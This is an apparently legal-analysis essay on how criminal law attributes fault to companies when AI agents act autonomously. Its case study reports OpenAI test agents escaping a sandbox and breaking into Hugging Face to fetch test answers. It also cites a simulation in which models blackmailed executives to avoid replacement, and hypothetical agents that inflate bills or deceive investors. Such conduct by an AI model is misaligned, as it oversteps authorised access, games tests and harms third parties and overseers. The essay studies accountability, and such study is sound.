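# Corporate criminal liability when an AI agent commits the act: directing minds, employer liability and failure to prevent

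## Why a company needs a human mind to be guilty

Corporate criminal liability allows a court to convict a company itself, not only the people who own it, run it or work for it. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and be a defendant in its own name. In the United Kingdom, the Interpretation Act 1978 extends the word "person" in a statute to companies unless the statute indicates otherwise, and US federal law has a similar definition. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, counted more than 5,000 convictions of companies and other organisations in the year to September 2020 (*Corporate Criminal Liability*, summary, 2022). Many were for breaches of environmental or trading regulations, which lawmakers wrote with companies in mind. Fraud is harder to prove against a company because Parliament defined it for human beings, and a prosecutor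 must show what somebody knew and intended.

That difficulty grows when an AI agent does the act. An AI agent is software that chooses and takes its own steps toward a goal, such as sending messages, trading or using other computers. If it deceives a customer and nobody at the company told it to, the conduct looks like a crime, but perhaps no person had a criminal state of mind.

### Act and fault

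Most crimes combine an act (the actus reus) with a fault element (the mens rea), the state of mind or lack of care that the offence requires. The act can include its circumstances and consequences, and sometimes it is a failure to do something the person had a duty to do. In fraud by false representation, for example, the act is making an untrue or misleading statement. The Law Commission's full options paper sets out three fault elements for this offence. The person must know that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading, must be dishonest, and must intend a gain for themselves, or a loss or risk of loss to somebody else. The prosecution must prove all three to secure a conviction.

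Intention is the most demanding of the common fault elements. A trader who burns down a warehouse to destroy the stock intends to destroy it. A court may also find intention where a person foresaw a result as virtually certain but did not aim at it (oblique intention). The court does not have to do so, and the usual example is a doctor who gives a drug to relieve pain, knowing that it will hasten the patient's death.

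The fault element in perjury is knowledge, so the witness must know that the statement is false or believe it not to be true. Knowledge generally includes wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A dealer who never opens a crate because he suspects it holds stolen goods may count as knowing that it does.

A person is reckless when they know of a risk and unreasonably take it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for US practitioners, gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian who walked two large dogs unmuzzled through an apartment building after about thirty incidents in which they had threatened or attacked people and other animals. The dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller had not wanted that, but she knew the dogs were dangerous and walked them unmuzzled anyway.

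Negligence is a failure to meet a required standard of conduct. It is hardly a state of mind, since a careless person may have had nothing in mind. Few serious offences are based on negligence. One is causing or allowing a child or vulnerable adult to die by an unlawful act, and a member of the household can be guilty of it for failing to see a danger they should have seen.

Strict liability offences require no proof of fault for at least one element of the offence. A licensee who sells alcohol to a seventeen-year-old commits an offence even if they honestly believed the buyer was an adult. When a company uses AI agents, the choice of offence therefore determines how much a prosecutor must prove about anyone's state of mind.

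### Lending a company a state of mind

The Law Commission writes that "corporate bodies do not have mental states". They also act mostly through people. To convict a company of fraud, a court therefore needs an attribution rule, which determines whose acts and state of mind count as the company's. Strict liability offences are simpler because there is no state of mind to attribute, and courts are often willing to hold the company liable for what its staff did. For other offences, the choice of attribution rule can determine whether the company is convicted.

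The traditional rule in the United Kingdom is the directing-mind test, also called the identification doctrine. A company has the fault element of an offence only if someone who embodies its "directing mind and will", normally a board member, has it. A broader statutory rule has also applied since 29 June 2026. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that section 250 of the Act makes a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), anyone with influence over decisions is a senior manager, whatever their job title, and good compliance procedures are no defence.

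Most jurisdictions in the United States use respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee or agent of any rank commits within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit.

Failure-to-prevent offences, the third approach, make a company guilty of an offence of its own when an associated person commits a listed crime, known as the base offence, usually for the company's benefit. An associated person is an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent such crimes. Parliament has created such offences for bribery, for the facilitation of tax evasion and, since September 2025, for fraud in large organisations. According to *Corporate Prosecutions*,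 guidance shared by the Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office, prosecutors need not show that the company intended the crime or knew of it.

The Law Commission observed that failure to prevent, the last of these approaches, "suggests negligence rather than direct culpability", so a conviction may understate what a complicit company did. It also thought a country with respondeat superior would have little use for such offences, because the company would already be guilty of the employee's crime.

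All three approaches still start from a person who has committed an offence. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, argues that the American rule, respondeat superior, presupposes a culpable human whose intent a court can impute to the company. The senior manager rule requires a senior manager to commit the offence, and failure to prevent requires an associated person to commit the base offence. If the associated person is itself a company, such as a subsidiary, the search for a guilty human moves to that company.

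### What an AI agent is, and is not, in law

In older, rule-based software, developers wrote the rules that turned an input into an output, so a human had in some sense specified whatever the program did. An AI agent works out its own route to a goal. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, chooses a destination, searches for rooms, keeps to the budget and buys the flights, and it may negotiate the room price with the hotel's own AI agent. The traveller chose none of these steps. This is goal-only delegation, which means giving an AI agent a target without saying how to reach it.

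The hotel room example is uncontroversial. But the Commission also imagines two agents from competing companies that interact in a market and collude on price without either company's knowledge. The delegation has then produced something that looks like a cartel, even though no human agreed to one.

Instructing an AI agent to behave well may not prevent such conduct. The Commission describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic gave sixteen models access to e-mail and sensitive information in a simulated business. Anthropic either told the models that the company would replace them or changed the company's objectives to conflict with the models' assigned goals. In some runs the models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to fictional competitors, even when expressly told not to. A simulation cannot establish how often a deployed agent would do this, but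 it is relevant to recklessness because a manager who has read such results will find it harder to deny being aware of the risk.

An AI agent cannot be sued or prosecuted because it has no legal personality. When an offence requires knowledge, the knowledge that counts is a person's. Legal systems chose this rule and could change it. India has recognised temples as legal persons, and New Zealand has recognised a river. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has that status yet, and that punishing one would be difficult because it has no body to put in jail.

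The Law Commission sets out arguments for and against giving AI systems legal personality. It might fill gaps in responsibility and encourage innovation. But developers might use the systems as "liability shields" against claims they ought to meet themselves, and a judgment against a system would be meaningless unless the system had its own money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which argues for far-reaching reform of the criminal law, also rejects criminal responsibility for AI agents, because it is difficult to give them traceable identities and to assign them intent.

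An AI agent is not an employee either. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for the wrong of another, so it requires two persons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that works to clarify how English law applies to new technology, adopted this reasoning in a legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce concluded that an AI tool is not a person and that nobody can be vicariously liable for its actions, although an employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses it. The statement covers non-deliberate harm in private law and not criminal law, but an AI tool is not a person in criminal law either.

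In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, and the word ordinarily has this meaning in respondeat superior and in the failure-to-prevent statutes. Engineers borrowed the word for software, but calling an AI system an agent does not make it a legal agent or an associated person.

### The liability gap

The Law Commission says there is a "liability gap" when no natural or legal person is liable for harm an AI system causes or for its other conduct. Its criminal example is a company whose system sends false statements to investors without any employee knowing. *Artificial Guilt?* calls the same problem an "accountability gap", with real victims and no obvious person to punish, though Just Security adds that the dilemma is not entirely new.

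*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that the gap threatens to undermine the criminal justice system. It proposes strict liability for people who use or task AI agents where the risk is common knowledge, and offences of intent for those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. The Law Commission is more cautious. It says that autonomy makes gaps possible but not certain, and that a gap is not automatically a defect. People and companies already cause harm for which nobody is liable, and only some conduct is criminal. The question is whether a given gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

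The Commission's example from the civil law of negligence helps to show why. A domestic robot injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had tested it rigorously, had designed it to recognise people and avoid harming them, and had never seen it cause such an injury. A court might well find the harm foreseeable, since a machine that shares a room with an infant might hurt the child somehow. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they broke no duty and are not liable. Most people would accept that result, and would be even less willing to see the makers convicted of a crime.

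The Commission's caution seems the better starting point. Fault elements exist so that courts acquit people who were not to blame, and an acquittal on that ground is the intended result. The case is different when someone suspected what the agent would do, or deliberately avoided finding out, but the attribution rule cannot connect that person to the company. The two cases can look the same from outside, because in both the software committed the harmful act and no guilty person is visible.

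### The company and the individual

Whether the company is criminally liable for the act is a separate question from whether any person is. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. *Operational Agency* treats the case as a warning that blame may fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had over the system.

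Convicting only the company also has drawbacks. A court cannot imprison a company and can generally only fine it. An old objection to corporate liability, which the Law Commission considered in the early 1970s, is that innocent shareholders bear the cost. The reply is that shareholders take the profits and accept the risk of bad management, and it is unclear why criminal mismanagement should be an exception. A fine can also take away gains that the company would keep if only an employee went to prison. Neither kind of conviction can replace the other, and the Crown Prosecution Service tells its prosecutors that a case against a company should not be a substitute for prosecuting culpable individuals.

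Anyone judging an AI agent's conduct should begin with the act and the offence, because the offence determines which fault element, if any, the prosecution must prove. They should then establish what the people who deployed, instructed and supervised the agent intended, knew or suspected. Until that is clear, there is nothing to attribute, so they should apply the directing-mind test, the senior-manager rule, respondeat superior and the failure-to-prevent offences only afterwards. The liability of individuals is a separate inquiry that comes next. The last step is to check for engineered deniability, which means arranging instructions, staffing, monitoring or records so that nobody can show that any individual knew or intended anything. An investigator who has found no guilty mind still has to determine whether none existed or someone made sure it would not be found.

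## Fixing the act and choosing the offence

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there. Much of the difficulty in bringing charges comes from the wording of the main US hacking offences, and it arises before anyone has to decide whose state of mind counts as OpenAI's.

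### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit weaknesses in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first statement about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most they could do. It also meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them. Staff had told the agents to attack software inside the test, but nobody had told them to enter another company's computers.

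Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The attack lasted about two and a half days according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, though other accounts say it lasted less than two. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

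OpenAI had seen warning signs before the break-in, which began around 10 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to late May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed some of the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' message board.

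Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The Attorney General alleges instead that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A court may have to decide which account is correct, but in both, OpenAI found out after its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

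Some of the agents generated text that flagged the problem. In a passage OpenAI published, one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that in an e-mail, it would be powerful evidence of knowledge. Because software generated it, the passage is evidence of what happened but is not itself anyone's knowledge, though it could matter a great deal if a member of staff read it at the time.

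### Where the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act puts the fault

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) is the main US federal hacking statute. In most of its offences, a fault element can attach to the entry into the computer and to what follows from it. The following offences are closest to the facts.

| Offence | Conduct | Fault as to the entry or transmission | Fault as to the result |
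|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Obtaining information by unauthorised access | Intentional access | None |
| 1030(a)(4) | Obtaining something of value by unauthorised access that furthers a fraud | Knowing access | Intent to defraud |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Causing damage by unauthorised access | Intentional access | Recklessness |
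| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Causing damage and loss by unauthorised access | Intentional access | None |

The other offences in section 1030(a) fit the facts less closely. They concern national security secrets, federal government computers, trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and extortion.

The agents entered Hugging Face's computers and took information, so section 1030(a)(2) looks like the natural charge. The prosecution would have to find a person who intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to get into the test programs, which the staff had every right to attack, but not into Hugging Face's computers.

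Section 1030(a)(4) is even harder to satisfy because it also requires someone to have intended to defraud. The agents were cheating on a test set by their own operator, and no human appears to have wanted them to cheat. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires a person to have knowingly sent harmful code and intended it to do harm.

That leaves section 1030(a)(5)(B), which has a recklessness standard. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, base the case for liability on this provision. They think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk when it told a highly capable model to exploit vulnerabilities, removed the safeguards and left the model some connection to the outside world.

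The argument is a plausible account of recklessness, but the recklessness in section 1030(a)(5)(B) relates only to the damage. The defendant must first have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. Similarly, a statute that punished burglars for recklessly damaging the houses they break into would not cover a neighbour who carelessly let a dog into a house, however foreseeable the damage. Section 1030(a)(5)(C) confirms this reading because it requires no fault as to the damage but still requires intentional access.

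Section 1030(a)(5) also requires damage, which the Act defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file does not obviously impair it, so prosecutors would have to show what the agents altered or disrupted as well as what they took.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, takes the opposing view. He told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Johnson also cites the Department's policy for such cases, which requires prosecutors to be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody has shown that any person at OpenAI knew on 10 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face, or were about to be.

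Bailey's argument is stronger on the published facts. That could change if, for example, internal messages showed that someone had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue. From that moment, that person would have known of the access and chosen to allow it. A prosecutor would want to know who saw what between 10 and 13 July. The warnings in May and June would matter mainly as a reason to investigate.

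### Morris and Bowen

No court has yet applied the Act to an intrusion that an AI agent carried out on its own. Cohen and colleagues offer two older cases as guidance.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a self-copying program. It spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove that he intended the damage, but the court held that, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it then stood, the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

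That helps a prosecutor who cannot prove intended damage, but only if the prosecutor can prove intended access. Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no right to enter, and misjudged how fast it would copy itself. OpenAI misjudged whether its agents would enter other people's computers at all.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars, N.A.* (2021) concerned a software update that Porsche sent remotely to its cars, causing damage it had not intended. A federal court in Georgia found that the claimant had adequately alleged intent under the Act. The case is weaker support than *Morris* because it was civil, the court was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient, and Porsche had chosen to send the update. In both cases, a human meant the code to reach the computers it harmed.

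Cohen and colleagues also raise the possibility of a civil claim under section 1030(g), which allows a person to sue if they suffer damage or loss. The claimant must still show a violation of the Act, so the missing intention is an obstacle here too. Section 1030(g) also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which is roughly how a claimant would otherwise describe the incident.

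English law has a similar structure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, which does not seem to describe OpenAI. Section 3 extends to people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must know that their act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya suggests that there may be a gap in the legislation, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offence. The criminal act would then be the release, which humans did deliberately, and the prosecution would no longer need to prove that a human intended the break-in.

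### How the authorities have responded

On 2 June 2026, a month before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. The order may well affect which cases prosecutors investigate, but it cannot remove an element of an offence that Congress wrote. It also applies more clearly to a person who uses AI to break in than to one whose AI broke in unasked.

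FBI Director Kash Patel has since described a narrower target. He told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation at that point. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the published reports would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", but the Act does not allow prosecutors to substitute one for the other.

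State officials have relied on civil powers. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). California then served an investigative subpoena, as Duball reported at the start of October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware's Department of Justice also served one, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information without accusing it of a crime, but it could produce the evidence about individuals that a prosecutor now lacks.

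California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The California Attorney General can therefore rely on the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which would not be enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

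An earlier private suit comes closer to a criminal allegation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges a violation of section 502 of California's Penal Code, which covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST brings the claim through the Unfair Competition Law and asks for an injunction, not damages.

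LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, which prevents a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Together with the words about causing access, this gives LASST a good answer to the objection that the agents did the hacking and OpenAI did not. It is less clear that the section deals with the word "knowingly", because a company that says it did not know of the access is denying part of the claimant's case, not blaming the AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST must also show that the incident injured it, which is harder because Hugging Face was the victim. As evidence of injury, LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing others about the attack.

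### False statements to investors

In the Law Commission's investor example, an AI agent sends false statements without any employee knowing, because it has learned that false statements sell. The example shows that a lot can depend on the choice between two offences that cover the same conduct.

Fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, requires dishonesty as well as knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 covers only statements that may induce someone to make or give up certain investments, but it is easier to prove. The person must know that the statement is false or misleading in a material respect, or be reckless about whether it is. They must also intend the statement to induce such a decision, or be reckless about whether it may. The reckless version does not require dishonesty. Both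 offences carry a maximum of ten years in prison.

If the finance director tested the agent carefully and had no reason to suspect it, neither fraud nor the section 89 offence fits. If investors have complained about specific false claims and the director leaves the agent running because sales are good, both may fit, because knowing that a statement might be untrue is enough knowledge for fraud and a jury could well find the conduct dishonest. The choice of offence matters in the cases between these two. For example, a director might realise that the agent sometimes invents figures, but sincerely and unreasonably rely on a weekly spot check to catch the worst of them. A court could find that director reckless under section 89, but a jury might hesitate to find dishonesty, and the fraud charge would then fail.

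Fraud is also difficult to prove here because the Act requires knowledge about the statement itself. A director may know that a few of the agent's ten thousand messages are probably false without having seen the one that deceived a particular investor. A prosecutor would have to argue that knowledge about the batch is knowledge about the message. Recklessness suits this situation better, because a director can naturally be described as running a risk across a whole course of dealing.

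### Who makes a statement that no human wrote?

Under either offence, someone must "make" the statement. If an employee reads and approves the agent's draft, the employee makes the statements in it, just as a manager makes the statements in a letter that an assistant drafted. It is harder to say who made the statement when nobody read the message before the agent sent it.

Parliament wrote section 2(5) of the Fraud Act to catch people who lie to machines. Under it, a person can make a representation by submitting it to a device designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. Parliament did not say who makes the representation when a machine gives a person false information.

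In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether to communicate it. The Court compared this to a speech, which belongs to the speaker even when somebody else drafted it. An English criminal court would not have to follow a US civil case, but the reasoning is attractive here because the investor messages go out in the company's name, from its account, and the company can stop them at any time. On that approach, the company made the statements in those messages. The prosecution would then need to prove that a person whose state of mind counts as the company's had the required knowledge or recklessness.

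Prosecutors can also look for a later act by a human. If the finance director reads the sent messages, finds that they are false and says nothing, that silence may itself be an offence. Section 89 also covers the dishonest concealment of material facts, and section 3 of the Fraud Act covers a dishonest failure to disclose information that a person has a legal duty to disclose. Neither offence depends on who made the original statement. If the company keeps taking investors' money for a month after the discovery, its conduct in that month may be easier to prosecute than the sending of the messages.

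### Innocent agents and unexpected choices

Under the innocent-agent rule, a person who gets someone else to carry out a criminal act is guilty as though they had done it themselves, if the other person lacks the fault that the offence requires. In *R v Butt* (1884), a man gave false information to a bookkeeper, who entered it in the accounts without knowing that it was false. The man was guilty of falsifying the accounts.

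A court can apply the innocent agency rule to an AI agent by treating the software as a tool, even though the innocent agent in the old cases was a person. If a director tells the software to send investors figures that the director knows are false, the court can reach the same result as it would with an innocent human agent. US federal law has a statutory equivalent in section 2(b) of title 18, which punishes someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly.

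These rules supply only the act, so the person behind it must already be at fault. A hacker who used an agent to attack Hugging Face could not avoid liability under them by blaming the agent. The rules do not supply the missing intention in OpenAI's case, because there may have been no guilty person behind the agents.

A defendant may also argue that the agent's unexpected choice broke the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin had not caused the user's death, because the user had made a free, voluntary and informed decision to inject himself. The rule exists because the law treats adults as responsible for what they choose to do. An AI agent bears no such responsibility, so its choices should not break the chain, however sophisticated they look. No reported English criminal case appears to have decided the point.

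It would be more natural to treat the agent's choice as courts treat other intervening events, and ask whether it was so extraordinary that the defendant's conduct no longer counts as a cause. That conduct can still count as a cause when the result comes about in a strange way. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse put it aside, but the nurse's small child found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder even though she had never imagined the death happening that way.

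But Michael intended the death, whereas a company that set its agent a sales target may have intended nothing unlawful. Whether the event was extraordinary depends largely on how it is described. It is not very surprising that an agent rewarded for sales would exaggerate to investors. The Hugging Face case is more contestable. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and breaking into another company goes well beyond ordinary cheating on a test. But OpenAI also acknowledges that AI systems have long found unintended ways to score well, and it had given these agents the task of breaking into software. Their conduct looks much less remarkable if it is described as cheating by hacking. A court that took this broader view could find that OpenAI's decision to run the test caused the intrusion, but a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would still fail because nobody intended the access.

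## Testing the state of mind of the people who delegated

Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, give the example of a financially troubled hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the US government for its treatments. Staff tell the agent to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent calculates that the hospital needs more money to survive and begins assigning billing codes that inflate the government's payments. Peterson and Nolette argue that prosecutors will struggle with such cases because federal health care fraud requires a person to have acted "knowingly and willfully", and they think no human at the hospital did. At most, they think, somebody negligently failed to catch the errors.

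If those are all the facts, they are probably right. But an investigation would turn up facts that the example leaves out, such as what the staff asked for, how the agent behaved in testing, and what people noticed once receipts began to rise. Depending on those facts, the person behind the same inflated bills could be a fraudster, a reckless manager or an unlucky one.

### Intention

A person directly intends a result when they act in order to bring it about. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has shaped the criminal law of many US states, calls this acting "purposely". Under section 2.02 of the Code, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Mens Rea*, the test is whether the conduct was the person's "conscious object". The hospital's staff wanted more money, not false bills, so they did not act purposely. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of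 money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to form the company and organise its meetings. The user is shocked, and the paper likewise concludes that neither the user nor the developer intended a crime.

That case is easy because the user was shocked, but an instruction can cover unlawful means without naming them. Suppose the hospital's finance director had written, "If honest coding doesn't get us there, find another way." A jury could find conditional intention, which English law treats as a form of intention. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court gave the example of armed bank robbers who hope nobody will resist but intend to use their guns if somebody does.

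To prove direct intention, a prosecutor would start with the instruction, its earlier drafts and the messages around it. Test results could also be important evidence. If the director compared two versions of the agent, saw that one inflated bills and chose it because it brought in more money, the inflated bills look like part of the plan. A warning matters mainly because of how the person responded to it. Deleting the words "do not break the law" after a complaint from the compliance team would be strong evidence against a director. Leaving the words in is much weaker evidence of innocence, because they are easy to write and some models in Anthropic's simulated business disobeyed that kind of instruction.

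*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also suggests that a user who sets an agent to commit one crime is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. That overstates English law, because the paper relies on *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen*, a 1984 Privy Council decision that the court in *Jogee* rejected. Foresight of a possible crime is now evidence from which a jury may infer intention, but it is not enough by itself.

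A prosecutor who cannot show that anyone wanted the unlawful act may turn to oblique intention. The leading case is *R v Woollin* (1998), in which a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if he had appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this test was too low, and that death or serious injury had to be virtually certain and the defendant had to appreciate this. It replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

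*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reports that Hal Ashton has argued for using oblique intention to decide whether AI developers are criminally liable. The paper itself proposes looking at the "likely" indirect effects of what a designer directly intended. An English court would require those effects to be virtually certain, which is a much stricter test.

Delegating only a goal could still meet the *Woollin* test if the goal could not be reached lawfully. For example, a director might tell the agent to raise receipts by 40% in a quarter, with the same patients and prices, knowing that honest billing cannot do it. Even then, the agent might miss the target instead of cheating. The prosecution would also need test results showing that this agent cheats under this sort of pressure instead of reporting failure, and evidence that the director had understood those results. A general warning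 that AI agents sometimes misbehave would add almost nothing to the prosecution's case.

### Knowledge

*Operational Agency* argues that an AI system's autonomy leaves the human too far removed from the act to have the required mental state. That is often true when someone first switches an agent on, but it becomes less likely as people see what the agent produces.

Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows that a result will follow if they are aware that it is practically certain. They know a fact, such as that a bill is false, if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe that it is not true. English law has no general definition of knowledge like this.

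The instruction helps a prosecutor less here, because nobody learns that a bill is false by giving the agent a goal. Testing shows how the agent tends to behave, but not what is in any particular bill. The best evidence is usually a warning about the agent's actual output. If an auditor queries twelve bills and explains what is wrong with them, the billing manager who reads the query knows about those twelve. If the manager leaves the agent running and it uses the same code for the same treatment the next day, a jury could infer that the manager knew the new bills were false too.

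Peterson and Nolette pay too little attention to this passage of time. Their other example is a trading firm whose agent learned from a version of the US Code that predates 2010, when Congress expressly banned spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. The agent treats spoofing as legal and does it on a large scale. The firm's staff may well have known nothing about the outdated training material. But spoofing leaves a trail of cancelled orders, which a trader who checked the account each morning would find hard to overlook for long.

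### Recklessness and negligence

In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged eleven and twelve set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out, but it caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the boys had not been aware of the risk to the shop, however obvious it would have been to an adult. Whether taking a risk is unreasonable also depends on the circumstances the person knew about.

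The Model Penal Code also requires awareness of the risk, but the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and disregarding it must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. *R v G* sets no minimum size of risk, so in England even a small risk can be enough if there was no good reason to take it.

When a person gives an agent only a goal, recklessness fits a prosecutor's case better than intention or knowledge does. The instruction shows how much the person left to the agent, and whether anyone checked the bills before they went out. A test report can show that the person was aware of the risk and how easily they could have reduced it. But a clean report may mean little. If an agent inflates one bill in 200, a test of 100 bills has a 61% chance of finding nothing, and a 95% chance of catching at least one inflated bill requires testing about 600. A director who relied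 on the smaller test may have honestly believed that the agent was safe. That belief is harder to accept if the director's own engineers had explained how little the test proved.

Two cases that Just Security compares show how much warnings matter. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known about a design flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Marjorie Knoller, the dog owner in California, was convicted after receiving repeated and specific warnings about her own animals. Just Security infers that a court would probably find an AI developer reckless only if it had ignored concrete warnings about serious harm and rejected feasible safeguards. This inference is a sensible guide to how prosecutors choose cases, but it is weaker evidence of what the law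 requires. Juries don't give reasons, and the Ford acquittal may have depended on the evidence rather than the legal standard.

Many continental European systems recognise only intention and negligence, so courts must treat conscious risk-taking as one or the other (Giannini and Kwik, 2023, *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*). People who accept the harmful result if it occurs act with *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention, while those who unreasonably trust that no harm will occur are only negligent. A finance director who thinks "if a few bills are wrong, so be it" would be reckless in England, but could have acted intentionally under a continental code.

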